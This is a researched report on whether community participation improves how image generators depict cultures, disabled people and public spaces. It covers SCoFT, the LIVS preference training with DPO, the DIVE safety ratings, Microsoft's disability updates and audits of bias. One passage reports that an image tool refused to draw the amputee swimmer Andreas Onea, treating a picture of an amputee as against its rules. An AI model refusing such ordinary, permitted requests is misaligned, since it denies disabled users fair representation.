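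Nine weavers and 30 members of the public rated the new patterns, and both groups gave average scores above the midpoint of the scale. For the most complex patterns, the weavers' authenticity scores were close to 4.5 out of 5. But neither group rated patterns from the unaltered model. The generator also started each new pattern from a picture of a real Ulos, so some of the authenticity may have come from that picture rather than the training. The weavers acted mainly as judges, so their approval is weak evidence of what happens when weavers choose the training pictures.

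The choice of base model can also affect the results. In *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles* (2026), three experienced weavers looked at patterns from two models that researchers had fine-tuned for Ulos. They criticised many of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 patterns, while those from Protogen x3.4 matched the look and practical limits of weaving better. A community could therefore supply excellent pictures and still get poor results if a developer chose the wrong base model.

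Institutions also collect cultural pictures themselves. *CRAFT* (2025) reports that Kandinsky 3.1 showed more cultural awareness after extra training on a collection about Russian culture. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic AI models, reports that its team considered several recent generators and then tried more than 60 ways of training on pictures the team had curated. Because there are so many settings to adjust, a fair test of whether community members choose better training pictures than outsiders would have to put equal effort into training on each group's pictures. Otherwise, one model might do better because it was tuned better, regardless of who chose its pictures.

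Evidence on disability is even more limited. Liu and colleagues tried SCoFT on pictures of people with prostheses and found the results more accurate than the original model's. They show examples but report no survey of people who use prostheses. The three disability organisations that worked with Microsoft each have a library more than twice the size of any country's set in CCUB, but *Measuring Preferred Representation* does not report retraining a generator on these libraries.

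World Wide Dishes was made "to evaluate and finetune foundation models", but as of June 2024 its creators had used it only for evaluation, and it had not changed a generator. They urged caution about fine-tuning because they had reached volunteers through their own networks and the collection had many more dishes from some countries than from others. A model trained on it without correction could learn that imbalance.

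### Many communities in one model

SCoFT made a separate addition to the model for each country. That suits a Korean association that wants its own generator, but a popular product has to produce pictures of every country. Malakouti and colleagues found that training for one country could make pictures of others less faithful. After training for Iran, the faithfulness score for Iran rose from 3.31 to 3.89, while the score for China fell from 3.79 to 2.80 and the score for the United States fell from 3.92 to 2.48.

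Averaging the changes for Iran, the United States and China avoided this damage, but Iran lost most of its gain, scoring only 3.45. The researchers partly solved the problem with a penalty that keeps the model's internal responses to other countries close to what they were. GPT-4o also rated how well pictures of four countries, including Iran, matched what it expected of each country. The average rating was 3.42 for the unaltered model, 2.87 after ordinary training for Iran, and 3.73 after training with the penalty.

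A company could also keep the additions separate and choose one for each request, such as the Egyptian addition for "a person from Egypt". This would not help with "a doctor", which names no country, and someone would have to decide which addition to use for an Egyptian family in Paris.

### How much of a say the contributors have

*The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of collecting data from many people. In top-down collection, an organisation, often a company, hires data workers and tells them which contributions are acceptable. In bottom-up collection, any member of the community can contribute, and contributors help decide what to collect. CCUB has features of both. Contributors chose the pictures and the words, but the researchers set the nine categories, decided what the model should avoid and wrote the survey.

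*Measuring Preferred Representation* cites researchers who consider labelling data participatory only if the labellers have authority over how the problem is framed, for example by defining the categories. The contributors to CCUB would not meet this standard, but the leads of the disability organisations come closer because they named their own themes. The *Beyond Bias* participants went further in another way by training models themselves and seeing the results. At one workshop, they could also decide whether to share their pictures for training future models. They had no control over Flux itself, and many were uneasy about relying on commercial models whose training data they could not inspect.

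Bottom-up collection takes a lot of work that the finished dataset does not show. World Wide Dishes relied on community ambassadors, who spread the word through their own networks, built trust, made it easier to take part and explained what the project needed in terms that made sense locally. The team designed the website to work on slow mobile connections, and about 62 percent of contributors used a phone browser. The ambassadors and other volunteers were unpaid, though the most active could become co-authors of the paper.

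Choosing pictures from the web also raises a problem of consent. CCUB consists of links and captions, and Liu and colleagues state that they do not own the copyright in the pictures. The person who chose a photograph of a Nigerian festival agreed to take part, but the photographer and the dancers may know nothing about it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they began with a model whose makers had used people's pictures without asking.

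Contributors also can't control what others do with the method. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could easily reverse it to produce the most offensive pictures possible. In the triplet formula, they would only need to swap the community's picture with the old model's.

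## What happens when a model is trained on community ratings

People can also change a generator by judging the pictures it makes. They only have to choose the better of two pictures, not find photographs or write captions. Commercial developers already collect large amounts of this preference data. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LIVS* (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces) with Montreal residents, who compared generated pictures of parks, streets and squares.

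The raters had instructions to judge the place and ignore any people in the picture, so the results are only indirect evidence about how generators depict people. The results still deserve close attention because most of the raters had also helped decide what made a picture good.

### From 634 ideas to six criteria

The researchers contacted 100 community organisations, including neighbourhood councils, disability charities, faith groups and youth networks. They worked with 30 of them over two years and held 11 workshops and 34 interviews.

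In six of the workshops, a total of 28 people looked at pairs of photographs of existing public spaces and described their reactions. This produced 634 concepts, which the researchers merged into 35. Participants then ranked and refined the 35 until six remained:

- Accessibility means that people of all abilities can use the place, with the help of features such as ramps, tactile paving and clear signs.
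- Safety is freedom from crime, hazards and harassment.
- Comfort covers seating, shade, shelter, noise and cleanliness.
- Invitingness covers whatever encourages people to enter and stay, such as greenery or an open layout.
- Inclusivity means that the design shuts nobody out and supports cultural and religious needs, for example with signs in several languages.
- Diversity means that different groups are represented and that the place has a range of uses.

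In the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, which returns to the project, Mushkani (2026) reports that participants chose the criteria for their importance and local relevance as well as for how often they had come up. An idea could therefore survive even if few people had raised it.

At another workshop, residents wrote 440 prompts in small groups that each included a computer scientist and an urban architect. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated about 2,900 more. Stable Diffusion XL generated up to 20 images for each prompt, and software kept the four that differed most from one another.

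Eighteen people then compared the pictures on a website. Testers had found it hard to judge all six criteria at once, so each comparison showed two pictures and three of the criteria, picked at random. For each criterion, the rater moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. After removing quality checks and incomplete answers, the researchers had 35,510 comparisons for training, an average of almost 2,000 per person.

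The residents had real influence over the criteria, but Mushkani acknowledges that the research team decided how to merge the concepts, build the model and analyse the results.

### How a comparison changes the model

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion XL on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fine-tuning method that makes a model more likely to produce images like those people preferred. DPO learns directly from the comparisons, without first training a separate scoring model to guide the generator. It began as a method for language models, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models in 2023.

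The training program keeps a frozen copy of the original model. It adds noise to the preferred picture and to the rejected one, and has both the frozen copy and the model in training estimate that noise. With constant factors folded into β, the goal is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\right]$$

where

$$\Delta_w=\lVert\epsilon_w-\epsilon_\theta(x_w,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_w-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,t)\rVert^2$$

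x_w is the preferred picture at stage t of adding noise, and ε_w is the noise in it. The model in training estimates the noise as ε_θ, and the frozen copy estimates it as ε_ref. Δ_w is the error of the model in training on the preferred picture minus the frozen copy's error, so it is negative if the model in training does better. Δ_l is the same difference for the rejected picture. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets how much a difference in error counts, and 𝔼 is an average over the comparisons. Both models also receive the prompt.

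At the start, the two models are identical, so both differences are 0 and the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training lowers the error on the preferred picture by 0.0001 and raises it on the rejected picture by 0.0001. LIVS used a β of 5,000, so the number inside σ is 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the penalty falls to 0.31.

A tiny change in the errors removes more than half of the penalty, and the pressure for further change weakens as the gap grows. A high β therefore keeps the new model close to the original. This preserves what the model already does well, but it can leave the new pictures looking much like the old ones.

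### How an objection disappears

DPO needs one winner and one loser for each comparison, but a LIVS rater could give three answers. The researchers combined the answers by majority vote. In this invented example, the left picture shows a well-lit square with benches, and the right one shows a plainer square with signs in several languages.

| Criterion | Rater's slider | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.2 towards the left picture | Left |
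| Comfort | 0.3 towards the left picture | Left |
| Inclusivity | 0.9 towards the right picture | Right |
| Label used in training | | Left wins |

The rater had two mild preferences and one strong objection, but the label used to train the model reflected only the mild preferences. Averaging the three sliders would have put the right-hand picture ahead by 0.13. The label also trains the model to move away from everything in the right-hand picture, including its signs.

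Accessibility could lose out in the same way. Each comparison used three criteria picked at random from six, so accessibility appeared in about half of them, and the other two criteria could outweigh it each time.

Combining different people's comparisons into one training set also loses information. Suppose 15 of the 18 raters prefer entrances with steps and flowers, and the other three, who use wheelchairs, prefer entrances with ramps. For comparisons like these, the DPO penalty is lowest when σ equals the share of people who chose the steps, which is 15/18, or 0.83. Training therefore moves the model towards steps, though less far than if all 18 raters had chosen them. The formula gives being unable to enter a building the same weight as any other reason for a preference.

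Mushkani and colleagues recognise that the majority vote hides disagreement between criteria, and suggest that future work keep the criteria separate. They also trained some models on the ratings for a single criterion, which avoids the vote, but this did not always help. When they asked for an image of a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms, the model trained for accessibility added more stairs.

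One picture proves little, but such failures have a plausible explanation. Raters could choose only between pictures that Stable Diffusion XL had already generated, so if neither picture in a pair had a usable ramp, no rating could reward one. SCoFT did not have this limitation, because its contributors brought in pictures from outside the model. The model's weakness was apparent as early as the workshop where residents wrote the prompts. *WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) reports that participants there found the needs of people with reduced mobility poorly depicted.

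Workshop participants and planning experts also recommended a tool for redrawing part of a picture. A resident could use it to replace the steps with a ramp, and the corrected picture could then serve as a training example. This would combine the two methods, since residents would supply pictures as well as judge them.

### What the raters preferred

After training, participants compared pictures from the tuned model with pictures from the original Stable Diffusion XL. They preferred the tuned model about 700 times and the original about 300 times, and had no preference about 1,100 times.

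The tuned model therefore won 70 percent of the comparisons in which people chose a side, but only about a third of all comparisons. The 2025 paper gives that share as 32 percent of 2,200 comparisons. The thesis gives the total as 2,100, which matches the sum of the three counts and makes the share 33 percent. If each neutral rating counted as half a win for each model, the tuned model would win by 60 percent to 40 percent.

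This is a level 4 change on the six-level scale, because a research model produced different pictures and people preferred the new pictures more often than the old ones. The change is modest for two years' work, although much of that time went into agreeing on criteria that the city could use for other purposes.

After the training, the researchers saw clearer walkways and better seating arrangements in the pictures. Ramps, tactile paving and signs in several languages did not appear reliably, although the residents had named all three when they defined the criteria. Walkways and benches are common in pictures of parks, so the model probably had many good examples of them. Web captions probably seldom mention a detail as small as tactile paving.

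The gains were also larger for some criteria, namely comfort and invitingness, which had received more definite ratings during training. Neutral ratings were more common for inclusivity and diversity. Mushkani and colleagues infer that more data might improve the results. But when a criterion is easy to see in a picture, raters will give more definite ratings and notice improvements more easily. Visibility could therefore explain both patterns, in which case thousands of extra ratings for inclusivity might change very little.

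### Why half the ratings were neutral

The simplest explanation for the neutral ratings is that the two pictures often looked alike. In his later analysis, Mushkani found that neutral ratings were more common when the pictures were similar by CLIP's measure and when they were of poor quality. Raters were also neutral more often about pictures made from GPT-4o's prompts than from the residents' prompts, perhaps because GPT-4o's were less specific.

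The training settings may have contributed. LIVS used a learning rate of 0.00000001, so each training step changed the model only very slightly. In one set-up for training image models on preferences in *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), scores on five automatic measures ranged from 49 to 53 at the rate LIVS used, and from 69 to 88 at a rate 5,000 times higher. But with a much smaller trainable addition to the model, the higher rate made four of the five scores worse. These results suggest trying other settings before concluding that the residents' ratings could achieve no more. They don't show that LIVS used the wrong rate, because the projects trained their models differently.

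Similar-looking pictures cannot fully explain why raters so often left the slider in the middle. Neutral ratings followed much the same pattern in the training data, where both pictures came from the original model and software had chosen them to be as different as possible.

Another possibility is that a picture cannot show what the criterion is about. A photograph of a square can show a bench, but not whether security guards chase teenagers off it. Participants said that signs of inclusivity and diversity were often subtle or symbolic. The instructions made diversity especially hard to judge, because its definition included the representation of different groups but raters had to ignore the people in the picture. Raters who followed the instructions could judge little more than whether the place seemed to suit many groups and uses.

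Neutral ratings may also reflect indifference, or a view that both pictures were good in different ways. Mushkani found that neutral ratings for inclusivity and diversity remained common even when the pictures were distinct and of good quality, and takes this as a sign that people's values are contested. The evidence for that is weak. If values were contested, we would expect some raters to choose the left picture and others the right, but a rater who leaves the slider in the middle has taken neither side. Neutral ratings also persisted for the two criteria that are hardest to see, so the difficulty of showing them in a picture explains the finding at least as well. Mushkani also lists fatigue as a possible cause, and the website allowed up to 90 comparisons in a session.

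Researchers could easily tell these explanations apart by replacing the middle of the slider with several answers, such as "I see no difference", "a picture can't show this" and "both are good in different ways". Stronger training might help in the first case but not the second. In the third, a developer might want the model to keep producing both kinds of picture.

### Whether the ratings had to come from the community

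Most raters modestly preferred the tuned model, but two who had joined late and missed the workshops that produced the six criteria showed no preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that people who were less involved may notice the improvements less.

That could be a point in favour of participation. Someone who has spent hours discussing what makes a street accessible may notice an uneven path that a newcomer overlooks, just as the Sri Lankan workshop participant expected discussion to help everyone notice more. But it could also mean the test was too easy. The people judging the tuned model had supplied the ratings that trained it, and many had worked on the project for a long time. They may have recognised their own tastes in its pictures, or hoped to see that their work had made a difference. Most users of a planning tool will be like the two latecomers, since they will not have attended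 the workshops.

Two people are too few to decide between these readings. A better test would be to show the same pictures to several dozen Montreal residents who had no part in the project, after some of them had discussed the criteria. If only those who had discussed the criteria preferred the tuned model, the discussion would be affecting what people notice or value.

The larger gap, which SCoFT shares, is that the researchers compared the tuned model only with the original, not with a model trained on outsiders' ratings. Almost anyone might prefer a clear path to a broken one, so 35,510 comparisons by people in another city might have improved the walkways just as much.

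*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes two large collections of outsiders' ratings. One has about 434,000 pictures, and a single person judged each pair. The other, Pick-a-Pic, comes from a website where users write their own prompts and choose between two pictures or declare a tie. General ratings have their own biases. Pick-a-Pic contains a notable number of sexual or otherwise unsuitable prompts, and training a model on a scorer built from it may make the model more likely to produce such pictures even when nobody asks for them. This could worsen the problem for the Venezuelan woman who objected to sexualised pictures.

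Neither collection would be an ideal control for LIVS, because few of the prompts are likely to be about public spaces. It would be better to have people elsewhere rate the same pictures of Montreal on the same six criteria. The researchers could train a second model on these ratings, then have residents compare the two models' pictures without knowing which model made them. If residents preferred the pictures from the model trained on residents' ratings, that would be some of the strongest evidence yet that participation improves pictures. The instructions allowed 15 to 30 seconds for each comparison, so 35,510 comparisons would take roughly 150 to 300 hours of paid work. The pictures and the website already exist, so the experiment would cost much less than the original project.

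Outsiders who rated pictures on the residents' six criteria would still rely on the community's work, so the criteria would need a separate test. A third model could be trained on outsiders' ratings of which picture was better, made without the criteria. If the two models trained on the six criteria did equally well and both beat the third, the benefit would come from the residents' criteria and not from their 35,510 comparisons. Communities could then spend their time on the workshops and leave most of the rating to others.

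### From the research model to planning

Mushkani and colleagues suggest that planners could use the tuned model in public consultations to show residents several versions of a proposed park. The published accounts do not describe a planning decision that relied on the model. At the workshop where residents wrote the prompts, the researchers told them the pictures were conceptual and non-binding.

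The thesis proposes ways for a city to give residents more power over such tools. Standing panels of 12 to 18 people would review a system regularly and could recommend that the city pause, change or withdraw it. Officials would log disagreements and the reasons people gave, so that an objection would stay on record even if the majority rejected it. The city would not use generated pictures as evidence on any criterion about which raters were often neutral. This last rule would be useful even without the panels. A planner could show a generated picture to discuss where the benches should go, but could not cite it as proof that a square would be inclusive.

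The thesis gives an illustrative example of how these steps could fit into Montreal's purchasing and maintenance, but Mushkani states that no city has yet tested the framework through a full cycle of buying, using, correcting and retiring a system. The panels would also need money, access to the supplier's records and officials willing to act on their advice. The project has therefore produced criteria, data and a changed research model, but no lasting decision rights.

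The data may prove more useful than the model. Researchers can download the comparisons and the raters' descriptions of themselves, which the raters agreed to share. They could use the data to train a newer generator, or train one only on the ratings of people with limited mobility. Those participants generally gave the original model's pictures lower scores for accessibility or safety, information that is partly lost when a model is trained on everyone's ratings together.

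### Ratings from separate groups

Ratings from many more people give a better idea of how much pooling can hide. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate how harmful 1,000 generated pictures were, given their prompts. The raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and 20 to 30 of the groups rated each picture. The researchers called the collection DIVE.

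They then imitated an ordinary safety check, in which about five people rate a picture and the developer averages their scores. They repeatedly drew five raters from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, and looked for pictures that the group's raters would usually flag and the others would usually pass. Of the 450 pictures that concerned bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about 5 or 6 percent, that the remaining raters passed. A generator trained on the pooled ratings would learn to treat these pictures as acceptable.

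The differences between groups were otherwise fairly small. A randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Overall agreement among the raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so people also disagreed a lot within their groups. A separate model for each ethnic group would therefore still leave many members of each group dissatisfied.

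Some groups were more distinct when raters were grouped by more than one characteristic. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a result above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The figure was 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole and 1.39 for young Black raters, a difference that a developer who balanced the raters only by age would have missed.

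DIVE did not involve community participation in the same sense as LIVS, because its raters signed up individually through Prolific, the researchers wrote the questions, and nobody discussed what harm meant. Its "South Asian" category also covers several countries, although the Pakistani and Bangladeshi focus groups had objected to generators that made all South Asians look Indian. DIVE's design was better than LIVS's in one respect, because raters could answer "unsure" instead of choosing the middle of a scale.

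Rastogi and colleagues left training an image generator on the ratings to future work. They tried to make a small language model imitate each group by describing the group in its instructions. The correlation with the group's actual ratings rose from 0.02 to about 0.23, which is too low for the model to replace the people. Community scorers that learn from one person's ratings have done better in some cases, though on a different task.

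Work on language models suggests one way to test group-specific training fairly. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes using DPO to train a separate model on each demographic group's ratings, with balanced subsets so that a larger group would not get a better model just by supplying more ratings. For images, a developer could train one version of Stable Diffusion XL on wheelchair users' ratings and another on the same number of ratings from other residents, then ask both groups to judge the results. However, LIVS has only 18 raters, so a small group's model might reflect the taste of one or two people.

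Developers who want a single model have other options. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) lists several approaches from research on language models, including analyses based on social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions) and participatory ways of combining people's views. A developer could also train for the worst-off group. This is like scoring a picture by its lowest group average, and it has the same difficulty of deciding beforehand which groups count.

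Other researchers look for differences in taste without asking about communities. *Seeing Through Preferences* aims to recover hidden "neighbourhoods" of similar preferences, and *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) aims to adapt safety to the individual user. Personalisation could work well for the Montreal pictures, because a wheelchair user planning a park could get pictures that include ramps. It is much less suited to representational harm, because the person looking at the picture is often not the person in it. A teacher in Ohio who likes pictures of pyramids would get more of them without any input from Egyptians.

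## Whether participation has changed the products people use

Few people will ever use the research models that SCoFT and LIVS changed. Far more see pictures from generators in products such as Bing, ChatGPT and Gemini. Microsoft says disabled people have helped it improve one of these generators.

### Microsoft's pictures of disabled people

In May 2025 Microsoft's chief accessibility officer, Jenny Lay-Flurrie, announced in *AI in Action* that Bing Image Creator would now depict autism and Down syndrome more accurately. The company had worked with "individuals with lived experience", outside partners and AI researchers to learn how generators portrayed disability. The announcement included sample pictures, but not the participants' names, what they had decided or any measurements.

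It is hard to tell what improved in pictures of autistic people. Autism has no visible sign, so a "more accurate" picture could show a woman instead of a boy, or someone laughing with colleagues instead of sitting alone. An outsider who doesn't know what autistic people asked for cannot check whether they got it.

In November 2025, Microsoft extended the changes to images of people with dwarfism, blindness, low vision and limb difference, and to M365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. According to Disability Scoop's *Microsoft Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025), earlier versions had drawn people with dwarfism as fantasy characters and blind people in blindfolds, and could not draw limb difference at all. Microsoft said it had worked with disabled people and other experts to train its models. It also said feedback on the May changes had been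 "overwhelmingly" positive, but did not say how many people had responded.

If this account is accurate, the pictures from a released product changed (level 5 of the six-level scale), and disabled people had some part in the change. The claim about limb difference is the easiest to believe, because a generator that could never draw a missing limb and now sometimes can has clearly improved. How much power the participants had is unknown. They might have chosen training pictures, rated the results or only described their complaints to engineers.

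The November changes covered dwarfism and blindness, the same conditions as the picture libraries made by the Kenyan and American organisations. Thieme and colleagues describe adapting a model as future work, so the libraries may not have led to the changes. Both projects may have started from the same knowledge of what Microsoft's generators did badly.

By 4 November, users of Bing Image Creator could also choose a new model, MAI-Image-1, alongside OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). Someone who compared pictures of people with dwarfism from October and November might therefore have been comparing the output of two different models.

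### A missing arm

In the summer of 2025 Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer from Australia, uploaded a full-length photograph to ChatGPT and asked for a better headshot. *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases* (Rufo, 2025) reports that she specified she was missing her left arm from below the elbow. Every picture showed her with two arms or a prosthesis. Digital Watch's *A Paralympian’s fight to be seen by AI* reports that months later, after press coverage and updates to the model, ChatGPT produced a picture that looked like her. OpenAI confirmed that it had recently improved its image models, which could explain the result even if it consulted no one.

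Such improvements can have little to do with disability. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's image model three times since then, starting with GPT-Image-1.5 in December 2025. Axios tried the latest version for *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) and found it much better at keeping people and pets looking like themselves. A generator that copies an uploaded photograph more faithfully will get Smith's arm right more often, even if it has learned nothing about limb difference. Asking for "a woman with one arm" without a photograph would be a better test of what it has learned.

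Andreas Onea, the Austrian swimmer who leads one of the two groups behind Ottobock's picture libraries, had similar trouble. Zerfass describes pictures in which Onea had two arms, half an arm or a shapeless stump. Sometimes the tool refused the request on the grounds that a picture of an amputee would break its rules. More photographs of amputees would not fix these refusals, because the fault is in the safety rules.

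According to Ottobock, the amputees who made the libraries also decided what to leave out. Any developer can download both libraries without asking permission, which makes the pictures more likely to reach a product but also makes their influence harder to trace. If Gemini began to draw amputees well, the people who built the libraries might never find out whether Google had used their pictures.

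### Skin tone at Google and Adobe

Google's best-known project of this kind is the Monk Skin Tone Scale. Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, developed its ten tones from research in the United States and Brazil, advice from experts and "feedback from members of overlooked communities", according to Google's *Working together to build AI for everyone*. Developers can use the scale to check whether a dataset or a model covers the full range of skin tones. Outside groups, including Chronicon and RAMPD, also helped Google collect pictures of people with disabilities and chronic conditions. Google's *Why inclusive sets of images help us make better products* explains that product teams use such pictures to look for unfairness in models under development.

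These projects produced tests and data (levels 2 and 3), but neither account describes a resulting change to an image generator. A good measure also does not guarantee a good result, since Imagen 3 hardly ever generated the two darkest skin tones in Google's own test.

Adobe asks the people photographed for Adobe Stock, its picture library, how they want to be identified. It also changed Substance 3D, a design program that used to start with light skin and required extra steps to make it darker. Adobe's *Building with everyone is just building better* describes a neutral starting point and clearer names for skin tones. This changed a released product, but Substance 3D users choose the skin tone themselves, whereas an image generator usually sets it for them. Adobe lists fair and accurate representation among its goals for Firefly, its image generator, and assigns this work to an internal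 team that works with others in the company. The labels in Adobe Stock could eventually affect Firefly, which Adobe trained largely on that library, but nobody has published a test of this.

Companies may find it easier to let outsiders influence how models are tested than how they are built. Microsoft researcher Sunayana Sitaram says in the company's article on communities and AI that evaluation is one area where people can realistically have influence without the "huge resources" needed to build a model. Her team works with civil society groups in India to design tests for AI in health, law, education and finance. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says that work with communities in East Africa, South Asia and elsewhere helped inform a public ranking of speech-recognition systems for 39 African languages. Developers can ignore such a ranking, although it can put pressure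 on them.

### What audits of newer generators have found

Independent audits can show whether depictions are improving, whatever companies say about their methods. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion. They generated 2,000 pictures with each model, using requests for 20 occupations in five wordings, and used software to classify the people's apparent gender and race.

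| Model | Men | Shortfall of women in ten mostly female occupations | People classed as white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 41.1 points | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 39.8 points | 57.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 45.9 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 26.0 points | 62.0% |

The shortfall is the gap between women's share of the American workforce in those jobs and their share of the pictures. Women's share of the workforce averages about half across the 20 occupations, so even the best of the four models drew far too many men. Women are about 48 percent of American scientists but were only 1 to 18 percent of the scientists in the pictures.

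The newest of the four models was the best on gender and the worst on race, with the highest share of people classed as white. Only 0.7 percent of the people in all 8,000 pictures were classed as Indian. A developer that reported only the gender figures could truthfully claim progress while its pictures became less racially varied.

The audit has some weaknesses. Gupta and Brown checked the software's gender labels on only 50 pictures, though the labels matched the human reviewer's on 48 of them. They also ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, while Stability AI designed Stable Diffusion XL for 1,024 by 1,024, so that model might perform better in normal use. All four models are older than the generators in today's most popular products.

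Their evidence on a commercial model is thin. They made 100 pictures of five occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and report that 68.5 percent showed men, compared with 84.5 percent for the Stable Diffusion models. The 68.5 percent figure cannot be exact, because any share of 100 pictures is a whole-number percentage. They also used only one wording for GPT-image-1, although they found that wording can make a large difference.

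Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that Meta's Emu gave more balanced results than two Stable Diffusion models. In one example, DALL-E 3 drew only women for "a data scientist", which avoids the usual stereotype but shows no variety. Other recent audits also focus on gender or skin tone, including *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which covers Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, and *Strike a POSE* (2026).

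Counting the people in pictures can miss problems with the roles they are given. In *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation*, Ertman asked DALL-E 3 for a disabled doctor with a patient who was not disabled. The doctor had no disability in 64 percent of the pictures, and the patient was disabled in 70 percent. Many of these pictures would have passed a test that only checked for a disabled person.

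National stereotypes are harder to audit because software cannot easily recognise them. In *Back to the communities*, raters from eight countries judged one generator at a single point in time, so their ratings cannot show whether it was getting better or worse.

These results, together with the companies' own counts, suggest that some newer generators show more women than their predecessors, and that some can draw bodies that earlier ones could not. There is much less evidence that they have improved in how they portray countries and cultures.

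### Why an improvement does not show that participation caused it

Between Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of men fell by 11 percentage points. Stability AI had changed both the model's design and its training, and Gupta and Brown do not claim to know which change was responsible. Evidently, a shift that large can come with ordinary model development. If Stability AI had also held a workshop with women scientists that year, it could easily have credited the workshop with the shift.

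Developers can also change the pictures a generator produces without changing the model. Rewriting users' requests might remove most of the fantasy costumes from pictures of people with dwarfism, and stricter filters or a different default model in the menu could have a similar effect.

One way to allow for such causes is to compare the pictures that a company set out to improve with others that it left alone:

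$$\text{effect}=(A_1-A_0)-(B_1-B_0)$$

A is the share of acceptable pictures for the disabilities that the company worked on, and B is the share for those it did not. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. Suppose the company worked on pictures of people with dwarfism but not on pictures of people with hearing aids, and the acceptable share rose from 30 to 70 percent for dwarfism and from 40 to 65 percent for hearing aids. The 25-point rise for hearing aids is probably due to general improvements in the model, which leaves 15 of the 40 points for the company's work on dwarfism. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 310 pictures in each of the four groups, and more if many of them came from the same few prompts.

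A researcher could also send the same requests to GPT-4o through Bing Image Creator and through OpenAI's own service. If only Bing's pictures of blind people improved, Microsoft's changes would be the likely reason.

Even a clear effect would show only that Microsoft's work succeeded, because its staff might have done as well without disabled people's help. Almost anyone could have noticed the faults that the company has described in earlier versions: blindfolds, fantasy characters and an inability to draw missing limbs.

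Better evidence of participation's effect would be details that outsiders are unlikely to think of, such as the second step on a safe stool or the braille keyboard on a notetaker. If a developer's new generator drew these details soon after the developer received advice about them, and rival generators did not, participation would be a plausible cause. Anyone could look for these details without the company's records.

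### Where people take part in AI projects

Image generators are only a small part of participatory AI. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects from around the world, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian work. It included only projects that documented a way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions about an AI system. Many projects involved people at more than one stage.

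| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

People helped train the model in about 12 percent of the projects. In Delgado and colleagues' review, 10 percent of projects gave participants input into the model. The two collections overlap in subject but used different rules, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both figures suggest that participants seldom influence the model that produces the pictures.

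Early involvement could matter more than training if it determines what a system is for. Communities led 39 of the projects in Mushkani's collection, while only 6 were public consultations. This is much more encouraging than what Delgado and colleagues' review found, partly because Mushkani excluded projects that tested a product on users without giving them any influence.

The mapping does not include a count of the projects in which participation changed a system. People may have had a documented way to influence decisions without having any effect. Mushkani's team graded the evidence for each project and gave 98 the top grade, but the grade reflects how well public sources support the entry, not how much participants achieved. The collection also leans towards countries that publish such work in English or German, and about half the projects are in North America or Europe.

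Mushkani excluded projects documented only by a press release that gave no details of how participation worked. Microsoft's two announcements about disability would probably not qualify on their own, but its work with the three disability organisations is documented well enough to qualify.

### How advice gets lost inside a company

*Going public*, a study based on interviews with 12 practitioners and experts, helps to explain why so few cases can be traced. Interviewees said that participation in commercial AI labs was expensive, that separate teams did it without coordination, and that companies had no incentive to be open about it. They also found it hard to know whom to involve in a technology without a specific use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can ask its patients, but almost anyone in the world could appear in an image generator's pictures. The researchers concluded that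 participation gave people no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 official guidance documents, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The guidance recommended involving people in order to share power, anticipate risks and improve public oversight. The practitioners mostly involved people for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. A company with these priorities will listen to customers who might leave, but it has less commercial reason to listen to a Dalit woman who appears in a picture and has never used the generator.

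Advice from a workshop also has to be turned into examples or scores before it can affect training. If the team that holds the workshop does not do this, somebody else has to decide what the participants meant, and may not have time before the next release.

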